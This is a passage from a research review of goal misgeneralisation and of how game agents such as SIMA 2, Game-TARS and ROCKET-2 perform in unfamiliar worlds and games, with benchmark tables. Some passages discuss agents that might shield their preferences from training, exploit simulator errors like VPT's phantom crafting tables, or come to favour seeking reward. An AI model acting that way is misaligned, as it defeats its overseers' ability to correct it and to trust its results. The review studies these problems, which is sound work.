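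Persistence is also partly built into the method, because in the worked example training on a red cross can't lower the value of lozenges, so the simulated agent can't forget them. The example describes what happened in the mazes but doesn't explain why the networks didn't forget. VPT seemed to lose some of its rarer skills when RL ran without a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. The results differ possibly because the second-stage mazes contained no old goals, so the agents couldn't practise ignoring them. In VPT, making one action more likely always makes the others less likely in the same situation.

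The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents trained on the same task with different seeds can pursue different goals. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for using only one seed each. Their argument is reasonable for the averages, but less so for a single agent, such as the one that kept its preference for blue lozenges.

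### Early goals and early mistakes

The maze results support Turner's premise that an early motive can outlast later training and keep competing motives from forming. The agent that trained on a red lozenge and then a red cross did roughly what he predicted, because its existing preference for red hindered a new preference for crosses. But the same effect can preserve an early mistake. Suppose an agent first learns to like glitter and then trains on tasks in which every diamond glitters. Glitter already leads it to the reward, so it may learn little about diamonds. To correct this, the swaps need to separate diamonds from glitter before the preference for glitter is well established, or else overcome it once it is strong.

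Most agents valued both features of their goal to some extent, which fits Turner's view that agents learn stand-ins in addition to the intended goal rather than instead of it. But the weight each feature got depended on the network and the earlier training, not on which feature a designer might have cared about. Agents whose goals had included a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object, which fits Soares's expectation that varied training would produce varied motives.

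Turner's plan differs from the maze experiments in ways that could help or harm it. His agent starts with a concept of a diamond, whereas the maze agents started from random parameters. He would also keep rewarding the same goal throughout, while Brown and Young replaced it. The second stage of their training was no harder than the first, so the study can't show whether a preference survives when an agent becomes much more capable.

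The maze experiments give no evidence about reflection, because nothing in the task required the agents to represent their own training. They therefore had no way to protect a preference from training or to decide which preferences to keep. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether early training would still be impossible to game if the agent knew more. Testing these questions would require agents that can predict how a round of training will change them and act on that prediction.

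### When later training pushes the other way

The second stage of the maze study did not penalise an agent for keeping its first goal. Experiments with language models come closer to testing what happens when later training opposes an early preference, but they measure the opinions a model expresses, not the goals it pursues.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion changed during training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (behavioural cloning applied to written answers), changed the models' positions quickly. Training one model on real chatbot conversations raised the share of its immigration answers that were neutral by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the stage. Training the same model on a different set of answers made it more supportive of immigration but barely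 changed how often it gave neutral answers.

The next stage trained the models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and usually changed their positions much less. The two answers in a pair tended to take almost the same position, so comparing them taught the models little about which position to take. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that clearly disagreed, this kind of training could change the models' positions too. The early positions had lasted partly because the answers in the original pairs differed so little in position.

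In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the later training data did challenge what the models had learned early. The researchers fine-tuned 11 copies of a language model on answers to political survey questions. Across the copies, the share of these answers that matched the majority view among Democrats ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest matched the majority view among Republicans. The researchers then trained each copy again, using different mixtures of answers and different methods.

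A second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove the original political leaning from every copy of the model. However partisan a copy had been, it agreed equally with both parties once the share of Democratic answers in the new data was somewhere between 40% and 60%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, preserved more of the leaning. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side before they agreed equally with both parties.

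The original leaning was hardest to remove when the later training included GRPO, a form of RL that compares several of the model's own answers and strengthens the better ones. For some starting models, no mixture of data restored the balance. The leaning also persisted most strongly when DPO came before GRPO. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO gives a model less to learn from when most of its answers are the same. A model that always gives the Republican answer never produces a Democratic one for training to reward. Similarly, VPT's foundation model almost never smelted iron, so RL had little smelting to reward.

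Turner's plan also relies on RL after imitation, with the agent learning from its own choices. If these results carry over from opinions to motives, RL might preserve an early liking for diamonds or, equally, a mistaken liking for glitter. Another round of imitation might remove the mistake better, at least in situations that the new demonstrations cover. Liu and colleagues tested removal only on questions whose meaning the training data already covered.

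## How do recent game agents fare in worlds and games they never trained on?

Much of the evidence so far comes from small networks in mazes and simple platform games. Since 2025, several teams have built game agents on large models already trained on web text and images, and have tested them in new worlds and games. The scores mostly measure how often an agent completes a task, so they are better evidence of how much performance drops in unfamiliar settings than of whether lost skill or a wrong goal causes the drop.

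### New worlds in Minecraft

*OpenHA* tests the smallest change, a new map from the same generator. The agent is a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Its developers trained it on recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT. Before pressing any keys, the agent writes a short plan, such as attacking the oak log at a certain point on the screen.

The team designed and checked more than 800 tasks by hand. The tasks involve moving around and handling objects, using menus (for crafting or smelting, for example), or fighting. The agent attempted each task at least three times, always in a new world.

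ByteDance Seed (2025) ran a similar test of more than 800 tasks on Game-TARS, a much more heavily trained agent. It learned from over 20,000 hours of play in about 500 games, including a lot of Minecraft. The table gives average success rates in new worlds. STEVE-1 is the agent built on VPT that follows written commands.

| Agent | Moving and handling objects | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
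| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Game-TARS | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% |

The older agents score worse here than in their original tests, which OpenHA attributes to those tests covering fewer tasks. The low scores therefore don't show that new maps confused the agents. STEVE-1 and VPT hardly ever succeed at tasks such as fishing or killing a creeper (a monster that explodes). VPT can't take instructions, so it succeeds only when its usual routine happens to include the task.

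Neither team reports scores for the same tasks in the worlds the agents trained on, so we can't calculate a generalisation gap. The comparison between the two newer agents may also be slightly unfair. ByteDance lists the same figures for the older agents as *OpenHA* does, so it may have copied them instead of running those agents from its own starting points.

An agent's performance can also vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. One agent in the *OpenHA* experiments planned only in general movements such as "go forward". It killed a sheep in nearly every attempt, but it completed 4.3% of the combat tasks and none of the menu tasks.

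Training on other games seems to help in Minecraft. When ByteDance added 200 billion tokens (small pieces of text or image) from other games to the training data, the success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. Adding general image-and-text data and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. Each addition made the training both longer and more varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of variety.

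*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) compared familiar and new levels more directly. The team trained an agent to imitate play from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, in which an on-screen gamepad shows the buttons the player is pressing. Some of the ten test games have fixed levels, which the agent may have seen in training, and others generate new levels each time. The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between the two groups. But it made only 15 attempts in each game, and the fixed and generated levels came from different games, so this test could easily miss a moderate gap.

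### SIMA 2: new situations and new games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) distinguishes more carefully between what is familiar to an agent and what is new. SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games. Like a human player, it sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It receives a written instruction and can reply or write out its reasoning as it plays.

DeepMind built the agent from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of people playing three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky. For some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the action. For others, the player described their actions afterwards. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good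 recordings. The team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to keep the agent from losing what the model had already learned.

RL came next and used only the training games. Each task consisted of a saved starting point, an instruction and an automatic check for success.

The team tests SIMA 2 in two ways. A test with held-out states starts a training game from a saved point that isn't in the training data, so the agent has trained on the game's maps, menus and items but not on that exact situation. A test in a held-out environment uses a game or world that isn't in the training data, so the graphics, menus and rules can be new.

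Depending on the game, the judge is a program that reads the game's internal state, a program that looks for messages on the screen, or five people watching a video. In many tasks, the message must stay on the screen for several seconds, and some also limit how much the agent may do after it has finished. These rules make it harder to succeed by accident.

In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to the success rate of experienced human players under the same time limits. Some of these limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without time limits. SIMA 2 was weakest at fighting and gathering resources.

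The team measured success in two games held out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds up a Viking village. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up an object within reach. SIMA 2 could also do harder tasks, such as finding a distant campfire and walking to it.

In Minecraft, the team tested the agents on 50 tasks from MineDojo, a collection of tasks with written instructions, with 15 different set-ups for each task. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. A task apparently counted as completed if the agent succeeded at least once, so 26 out of 50 is not a success rate. One success in 15 attempts at each of the 26 tasks would give SIMA 2 an overall success rate of just 3.5%. The actual rate was higher, since SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both games.

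For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned a game's basics within two or three tasks. The team describes SIMA 2's first attempts as approaching the level of these beginners, but warns against making too much of the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

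The team compares SIMA 2 with experienced players in familiar games but with complete beginners in new games. SIMA 2 is therefore roughly "near human" in both, even though its performance is much worse in the new ones.

In another ASKA test, SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, as judged by a Gemini model. It then practised those tasks, and the team trained it on its own attempts and the judge's scores. After several rounds, it passed all of them. In a separate run, a Gemini model also chose the tasks, and the resulting agent got as far as building a shelter within an hour, well beyond the original SIMA 2. Both improvements came after training in ASKA, so the game was no longer new to the agent.

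The remaining tests are demonstrations without success rates. In The Gunk, a story-driven game, the player sucks up slime with a hand-held device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions along the way. It worked out from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down a mouse button. The team also placed SIMA 2 in realistic streets and landscapes created by Genie 3, a model that generates a world as the player moves through it. SIMA 2 could often find its way to a named object, although it had trained only in games and research environments. Most of these tasks involved only navigation, so they don't show whether it could do anything more complicated there.

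### Other agents outside their training games

ByteDance Seed tested Game-TARS on four browser games that were not in its training data. It did better than human beginners in two of them, a jumping game and a flying game. For each game, the team compared the agent's best result from at least five attempts with the best result from at least four people. Reporting the best of several attempts hides unreliable play. An agent that clears a level 30% of the time has an 83% chance of clearing it at least once in five attempts. The team also paused the games while the agent was thinking, so the results don't show whether it could keep up in real time.

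Game-TARS also did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all four maps in a version of the shooting game Doom. But its training data included many other shooting games, and the three general models had no comparable training in playing games. The result suggests that practice at shooting games carries over to a new one. It doesn't show how well Game-TARS would play an unfamiliar kind of game.

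After the main stage of training, Game-TARS sometimes pressed the space bar to jump even when its instructions said the jump key was the up arrow. The team fixed this by randomly reassigning keys in the recordings and stating the new keys in the instructions, so that the agent had to read them.

ROCKET-2, trained only on Minecraft play, moved to new games without further training (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*). A person outlines the target object in a picture rather than writing an instruction, and the picture can show the scene from a different angle than the agent sees. The agent must find the object and interact with it. During training, it also had to predict where the object was in its own view and whether it was visible. On three Minecraft tasks, it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 65% for a version trained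 by behavior cloning alone.

To test ROCKET-2 outside Minecraft, the team wrote a simple mapping from Minecraft's controls to those of the new environment. In a rescue simulation built with the Unreal game engine, for example, left click picks up an injured person and right click puts them down. ROCKET-2 had to find each person and carry them to a stretcher. It succeeded 38% of the time and came first out of 57 entries. The organisers' own system, which had a written description of where to look as well as pictures, succeeded 26% of the time. The team also reports that ROCKET-2 could move around and handle objects in Doom and in DMLab, a set of 3D research environments, but gives no success rates for either.

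Carrying someone to a stretcher may be harder than the Minecraft tasks, so the fall from 94% to 38% doesn't measure a generalisation gap. The test also left out much of what can make a new game difficult, because the team had already translated the controls and the outline showed the agent what to look for. ROCKET-2 mainly had to recognise the outlined object in unfamiliar surroundings and get to it. Cai and colleagues partly credit the result to its vision network, which had learned from ordinary images and which they left unchanged during training. They compared different versions of the agent only in Minecraft, so the comparisons don't show how much the network helped in the simulation.

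Magne and colleagues tested a weaker kind of transfer, in which the agent practises the new game before being tested on it. They trained NitroGen on everything except one game, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with a new network trained only on that game. The earlier training raised the success rate by 10% on average, and by up to 52% with only 30 hours of data. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise a 40% success rate to 44%.

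### Robot models at a game's controls

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, transferred least successfully. *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these models, all trained on robot arms, and two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on frames from 16 simple 2D games, including CoinRun. None of the five had any further training on the games. For each frame, they had to predict what an expert agent had done next, rather than play the game themselves.

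The main measure, macro recall, gives every action equal weight, however rare it is. For a game with K possible actions,

macro recall = (1/K) · Σₖ (times the model correctly predicted action k / times the expert took action k)

The best of the five, a robot model called OpenVLA, scored between about 8% and 12.5%, depending on the game. That is about as well as a model would do by giving the same answer for every frame. Such a model would always be right for one action and never for the others, so it would score 1/K in a game with K actions. Most of these games have nine or ten actions, which makes that 10% or 11%. The other four mostly did worse, partly because GPT-4o and one of the robot models often gave invalid actions, in some games more than 80% of the time.

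The models also kept repeating a few actions. GPT-4o often chose to move right, which is the way forward in many of these games. OpenVLA often chose to do nothing, possibly because of how its output was converted. It produces numbers meant for a robot arm, which the team converted into numbered game actions, and a number in the middle of the arm's range became action 4, "do nothing". The team also notes that the pictures were much smaller than those the robot models had trained on, and that one model, π0, received zeros in place of the robot joint data it normally takes as input.

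As with VPT's loss, predicting recorded actions well doesn't mean playing well. When ByteDance Seed compared two ways of training a Minecraft agent, the version that matched 59% of recorded actions completed fewer tasks than the version that matched 47%. The first version matched more by repeating its previous action. When the recorded action changed, it was right only 12% of the time, against 39% for the other version. Still, a competent player would probably match an expert more often than an agent that only repeated one action.

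The benchmark's successor, *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of tasks, including robot control and questions about pictures. Its only game is Overcooked, in which two cooks must work together. A 2026 workshop version is titled *Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?* GPT-5 did best on the questions but struggled with Overcooked. Magma, a model meant for both robots and computer tasks, often gave coordinates when the question asked for a label. π0 had lost its command of language and tended to repeat the fragment "increa".

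π0's developers had disconnected the part that produces text when they adapted the model for robots. The benchmark team reconnected it by putting π0's weights back into the original language model. The result suggests that training on robot movements had damaged what the model knew about language. SIMA 2 kept much more of its knowledge, probably because its training included ordinary Gemini data. Even so, compared with the original Gemini model, its score fell by 15% on competition mathematics and by 20% on hard science questions.

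All the models in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

### New to the controls but not to the knowledge

SIMA 2 never practised Minecraft before its test, but it is built on Gemini, which learned from the web, including its many guides to the game. The agent therefore didn't have to learn by playing what a zombie is or that crafting needs materials. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see how far the agent could use such knowledge. Any success there may come partly from that knowledge as well as from playing other games.

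Web knowledge alone wasn't enough to play well. On SIMA 2's training games, Gemini Flash-Lite without the game training succeeded only 3.2% of the time, and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. SIMA 1 had practised playing but had learned language only from the notes on its recordings, and it completed two kinds of Minecraft task. SIMA 2 had both web knowledge and practice, and it did much better than SIMA 1 or the Gemini models. But it also had an additional training game and a stage of RL, so the comparison can't show how much the web knowledge contributed.

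ASKA is a better test because it came out only in June 2024 and much less has been written about it. But it is still a survival game with campfires, tools and berries, so anyone who has read about other survival games will know roughly what to do. The Genie 3 worlds didn't exist until the team generated them, so no web page describes them, but Gemini has learned from plenty of images of real streets and forests. *PlaySuite* (2026), a newer benchmark of 5,734 open-source games, also can't rule out that models have already learned from its games or their source code, and notes that adding new releases would reduce this risk without removing it.

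Knowing where an agent's ability comes from makes it easier to predict where the agent will fail, because knowledge from the web helps only when the new world works as the web describes. One way to test where the ability comes from would be to change the game's rules, as *Mars* does when a tree yields stone. An agent that relied on what it had read would do badly there, while one that learned from the results of its own actions could adapt. None of the tests of SIMA 2, Game-TARS or ROCKET-2 described here changed the rules in this way.

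Web knowledge might also prevent some mistakes like VPT's attack on the villager, since a model trained on text about Minecraft may recognise a villager even when it stands where a tree trunk should be. But a model can recognise an object and still act on it wrongly, as when the robot model π0.5 reached for the wrong place.

### Half a minute of play

Most of these tasks are very short. ByteDance started each Minecraft task from a point where it could be finished within 600 steps. At VPT's rate of 20 actions a second, that is 30 seconds of play, far too little to get diamond tools. *GameWorld* (2026), which tests 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 games, allows at most 100 actions per task. Each action usually lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so a task usually takes less than a minute of game time.

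Failures compound over a series of tasks. An agent that succeeds at each task 72% of the time would complete ten in a row in only about 4% of attempts. If it could try each task twice, and a first failure did no lasting harm, that figure would rise to 44%. The true figure depends on how well the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, which short tests barely measure. Researchers also choose where each short task starts, while in a long game the agent has to continue from wherever its last task left it.

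The SIMA Team acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached its goal. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would make it respond more slowly. Game-TARS can remember more than 2,000 steps by keeping its written thoughts and discarding old images, but that is less than two minutes of play at 20 actions a second. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) measures play over shorter and longer periods separately, which should make it easier to see how long an agent can keep playing well.

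How a model controls the game also affects its score, so a low score may reflect the controls as much as the game. *GameWorld* pauses the game while the model thinks, as ByteDance did, so slow models aren't penalized. It lets some models choose meaningful actions, which a program turns into key presses, while others operate the keyboard and mouse themselves. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, notes that choosing meaningful actions helps some models but isn't consistently better.

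### Familiar and new settings compared

The two middle columns cover different tasks, judged in different ways, so the difference between their scores does not measure a generalisation gap.

| Agent | Familiar setting | New setting | Comparison in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Training games: about twice SIMA 1's success rate, close to experienced players | ASKA: more than 10 points above SIMA 1 | Beginners: about 32% on 25 tasks |
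| SIMA 2 | As above | Minecraft: completed 26 of 50 tasks | SIMA 1: 2 of 50; beginners: about 19% success on 16 tasks |
| Game-TARS | Minecraft, in new worlds: 55% to 72% | Browser games: ahead of beginners in 2 of 4 | Best result from at least four beginners |
| ROCKET-2 | Three Minecraft tasks: 94% | Rescue simulation: 38% | Organisers' system: 26% |
| OpenVLA | Robot arms: not part of the test | 2D games: about 8% to 12.5% macro recall | Always the same action: 10% or 11% in most games |

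## What narrows the gap?

Game-TARS, SIMA 2 and ROCKET-2 differ in size, data, controls and much else, so their scores can't show why one agent copes better than another in new settings. Experiments that change one part of training and keep the rest the same give better evidence. The simplest part to change is the number of environments.

### More levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) created CoinRun for this purpose and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a practically unlimited supply, and tested them on levels they had never played. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so agents with more levels played each one less often. The table gives the share of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

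| Levels in training | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent had nearly perfect training scores but failed a third of the new levels. When it was trained on 16,000, the gap almost disappeared. A smaller network trained on 16,000 levels also had a gap of less than two points, but it completed only 87.6% of the new levels. Its gap had shrunk partly because its training score had fallen by ten points.

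The number of training levels an agent needs to close the gap depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it, training on 16,000 mazes left a gap of about 12 points, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually also did better on their training levels. The researchers think this is because a large set of random levels includes easy ones that prepare the agent for harder ones.

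The researchers also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, as many older benchmarks do. The agents got through the first several levels in most games and appeared to be making progress. Replacing the sequence with random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere.

Other methods can narrow the gap without adding levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried several, such as covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles, on agents trained on just 500 CoinRun levels. Adding randomness to the agents' actions helped most. One way was to replace some of their chosen actions with random ones, which may have helped by putting the agents in situations they would otherwise have avoided.

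None of these tests could show what the agents were pursuing, because the coin was at the far right of every test level. The CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than they needed to close this gap. The extra levels varied the obstacles, so the agents got better at handling them. Randomising the coin's position in a few percent of training levels stopped agents from running past it.

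### Varying the goal as well as the map

DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), varies the goals too. It is a 3D world of ramps, coloured floors and movable objects, with up to three players. A program generates the map and builds each player's goal from simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". For example, a player may have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its goal along with the picture and earns a point for every step in which the goal is met. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

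Most random tasks would waste training time, because the agent would either fail them every time or find them too easy. Before adding a task to the training set, the program therefore has the agent and a control policy, which does something trivial such as acting at random, play it ten times each. It keeps the task only if the agent does better than the control policy but hasn't yet mastered the task. When Stooke and colleagues removed this selection but changed nothing else in the training, the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%. The tasks therefore had to be at the right level of difficulty for the agent as well as varied.

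The main test contained 1,678 combinations of map and game that the agent had never trained on. The agent played each one with seven kinds of co-player, for a total of 11,746 tasks. It earned some reward in 95% of them. In nearly all the others, it had to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that a human couldn't have solved these tasks either, so by their account the agent earned some reward in every test task that was possible.

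This measure is lenient because a single rewarded step out of 900 counts. An agent from an earlier round of training earned some reward in 91% of the tasks but was far less competent. To compare scores between tasks, the team divided each score by an estimate of the best any of its agents could achieve. On this scale, the earlier agent scored at least 23% in nine-tenths of the tasks, while the final agent scored at least 82%. The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The final agent met its goal in an average of 585 of the 900 steps.

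XLand's changing goals should make it harder for an agent to succeed with a stand-in goal. A purple sphere may be the target in one game and irrelevant in the next, so an agent that always went to purple spheres would earn little. This is an inference from the design, since the team didn't test for goal misgeneralisation. The agent also had two advantages over a Minecraft player. It was told exactly what would earn reward, and the controls, the physics and the kinds of object were the same in every test.

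### Generated tasks in Minecraft

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) generated tasks for ROCKET-2, the Minecraft agent that takes its instructions as an outlined object in a picture. The process has four steps:

1. A program picks a random seed and location and places some blocks or animals there.
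2. It takes a picture from a random viewpoint nearby and chooses an object that is visible in it.
3. It calculates where the object is on the screen from its coordinates in the game, and an image model traces the outline.
4. It moves the agent some distance away. The agent has to find the object and approach it, break it, use it or hunt it, and gets a reward if the game registers that it did.

This gave the team about 100,000 tasks without anyone designing each one. Many were harder than the three on which ROCKET-2 had succeeded 94% of the time, because the target could be as far as 60 blocks away and out of sight. The agent's average success rate on the generated tasks rose from 7% before RL to 28% afterwards. In archery, its success rate rose from less than 1% to 28%.

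As with VPT, the starting policy and the penalty for moving away from it both mattered. Agents that started without imitation failed, and when the team removed the penalty, performance became unstable and later collapsed. RL also improved only what the tasks rewarded. The agent may have learned pillar jumping and blocking with a shield from people, but no task specifically rewarded these skills, and it still rarely used them.

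The team then tested the agent in three settings outside Minecraft, with no further training and a simple translation of the controls. It did better after RL than before at collecting fruit in DMLab, at the rescue simulation in the Unreal engine and at driving a small robot car to a ball. In the harder version of the car test, the car had to drive around a paper box that hid the ball. The agent succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts before RL and in 8 of 12 after. Two equally good agents would differ by this much about one time in ten, so the car test is weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing together with the improvements in the two simulations.

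The agent was also still far from coping with real rooms when it drove the car. The car's camera was much lower than a Minecraft player's eyes, so floor and blank wall often filled the picture, and the agent failed on a longer drive through a marble hallway. Cai and colleagues didn't try the same amount of RL on fewer tasks, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the variety of tasks and how much from practice alone.

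### Practice inside a learned simulator

Cloning gives an agent no experience of its own mistakes. DAgger provides that experience but needs an expert. Ordinary RL also provides it, but the agent has to practice in the game itself, and a robot learning that way could break things. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues trained inside a predicted version of Minecraft, needs only recordings. It used 2,541 hours of the contractors' play from the VPT project and none of the web videos.

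Each practice run starts from a moment in a recording. The policy chooses an action, the simulator generates the next frame, and another part of the network predicts whether the agent has completed its current task. The policy then learns from these predicted rewards. The game itself runs only when the team tests the finished agent.

Hafner and colleagues tested this agent and several cloned agents in 1,000 hour-long games each. In every game, the agent started with nothing in a random world. The agents in the table learned from the same recordings.

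| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, from random parameters | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning, from a general vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning, from the simulator's network | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| The same, then practice in the simulator | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of practice. Practice made little difference to the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which the cloned agent already made in most games, but it raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points. After practice, the agent found diamonds in seven games, while the cloned agents never found any. When it succeeded in making an iron pickaxe, it took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 before practice.

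The first and third rows show a larger effect. Learning to predict the video before learning to act raised the success rate for the stone pickaxe from 54% to 89%. So an agent can learn more from the same recordings if it also learns what happens after each action.

During the test, the agents in the table got each task from a fixed list, from mining logs to mining diamonds, so they didn't have to work out the order themselves. A version of the third agent without these task labels made a stone pickaxe in only 38.4% of games. Seven games in a thousand (0.7%) is also far below the nearly 20% that VPT reached in ten-minute games, but VPT had practised in about 1.4 million real games.

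New seeds are a small shift, so the team also tested the simulator in less familiar places. The Nether, with its lava and red blocks, and the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers, look very different from Minecraft's ordinary world. The team trained a simulator on video from all three but gave it the players' key presses only for the ordinary world. To test whether it could predict the effects of key presses in the other two, they compared it with a simulator given all the key presses and one given none. It achieved 76% or 80% of the improvement that having all the key presses brought, depending on how the team measured the similarity between predicted and real frames.

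The simulator still needed training video of those regions. In an earlier test, a simulator trained without any video of the Nether made poor predictions there. The effects of the controls carried over, such as how the view moves with the mouse, but not knowledge of how an unseen place looks. The team tested only the simulator this way, so nobody knows how well the agent itself would play in the Nether.

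The usefulness of practice depends on how accurate the simulator is. A person playing inside this one could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator tested. But its memory covers less than ten seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else. A policy could learn to rely on such errors, much as VPT learned to collect phantom crafting tables. The higher scores in the real game show that this didn't spoil the practice here, but it could be a bigger problem in tasks that need a longer memory.

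### Demonstrations from generated games

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates both the games and the demonstrations. An AI coding agent takes a description of a skill, such as dodging or hitting a moving target, and writes a small game, a set of tasks, a program that checks for success and a scripted player. The scripted player reads the exact position of everything from the game's internal state, but it can act only through the mouse and keyboard. The team keeps only the player's successful runs as demonstrations.

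Some of the automatic checks guard against problems that affected earlier agents. Tasks come in pairs that share a scene but have different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. If a player can shoot the wrong colour and still pass, the team discards the game. The checks also catch games that a player can win by standing still, holding down one key or pressing keys at random.

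The team trained Script2Play, a model with four billion parameters, by cloning alone on 123 hours of scripted play from 41 generated games on the Roblox platform and 27 hours from Minecraft. To compare scripted demonstrations with human ones, they trained two copies of the same starting model on 429 Minecraft tasks, giving each copy about 8.7 hours of play. One copy learned from scripted play and the other from clips of VPT's contractors. On 136 held-out tasks, the copy trained on scripted play led by 10 to 18 percentage points after every pass through the data.

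This doesn't show that people are worse teachers, because the contractors were mostly playing as they normally would and another team cut the clips from their recordings afterwards, whereas every scripted run was made for one task. People given the same instructions might have provided better examples. With 40 hours of human clips, the model used menus better than the scripted copy did, though it wasn't better overall.

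Liu and colleagues also tested which skills carry over to games built with a different engine, the software that runs a game's graphics and physics. They trained models on different categories of Roblox game for the same number of steps and had them play three new games ten times. The highest possible score is 1.

| Categories in training | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Dodging game |
|---|---|---|---|
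| Shooting | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Obstacle courses | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Shooting and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

A model that had practised a skill could often use it in a game with unfamiliar graphics and physics, but without that practice it did little or no better than random actions. Wider training could also lower scores. Adding obstacle courses to training on shooting and dodging cut the score in the dodging game by almost half, because the model kept running forward and fell sooner. Less dodging practice probably doesn't explain this, since adding shooting games had also halved the share of dodging data without causing such a drop. The model seems to have carried over the habit of running forward from the obstacle courses, where it was useful.

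Script2Play also had trouble in versions of Doom where it had to search for enemies and supplies. It acts on the current frame alone and keeps no record of where it has already looked. The scripted players always had the location of everything, so their demonstrations may contain little searching to copy, and more demonstrations from the same scripts wouldn't correct this.

On OpenHA's Minecraft tasks, Script2Play succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Game-TARS, which had trained on far more play. But two general-purpose models, GPT-6.1 Sol (74.3%) and Gemini 4 Argon (82.7%), did better than both. Their broad training may improve play in new worlds more than any of the methods above, but this comparison can't show which part of it helped.

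### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

More varied training gives an agent more situations to learn from and also changes which of its strategies training strengthens. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during RL. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

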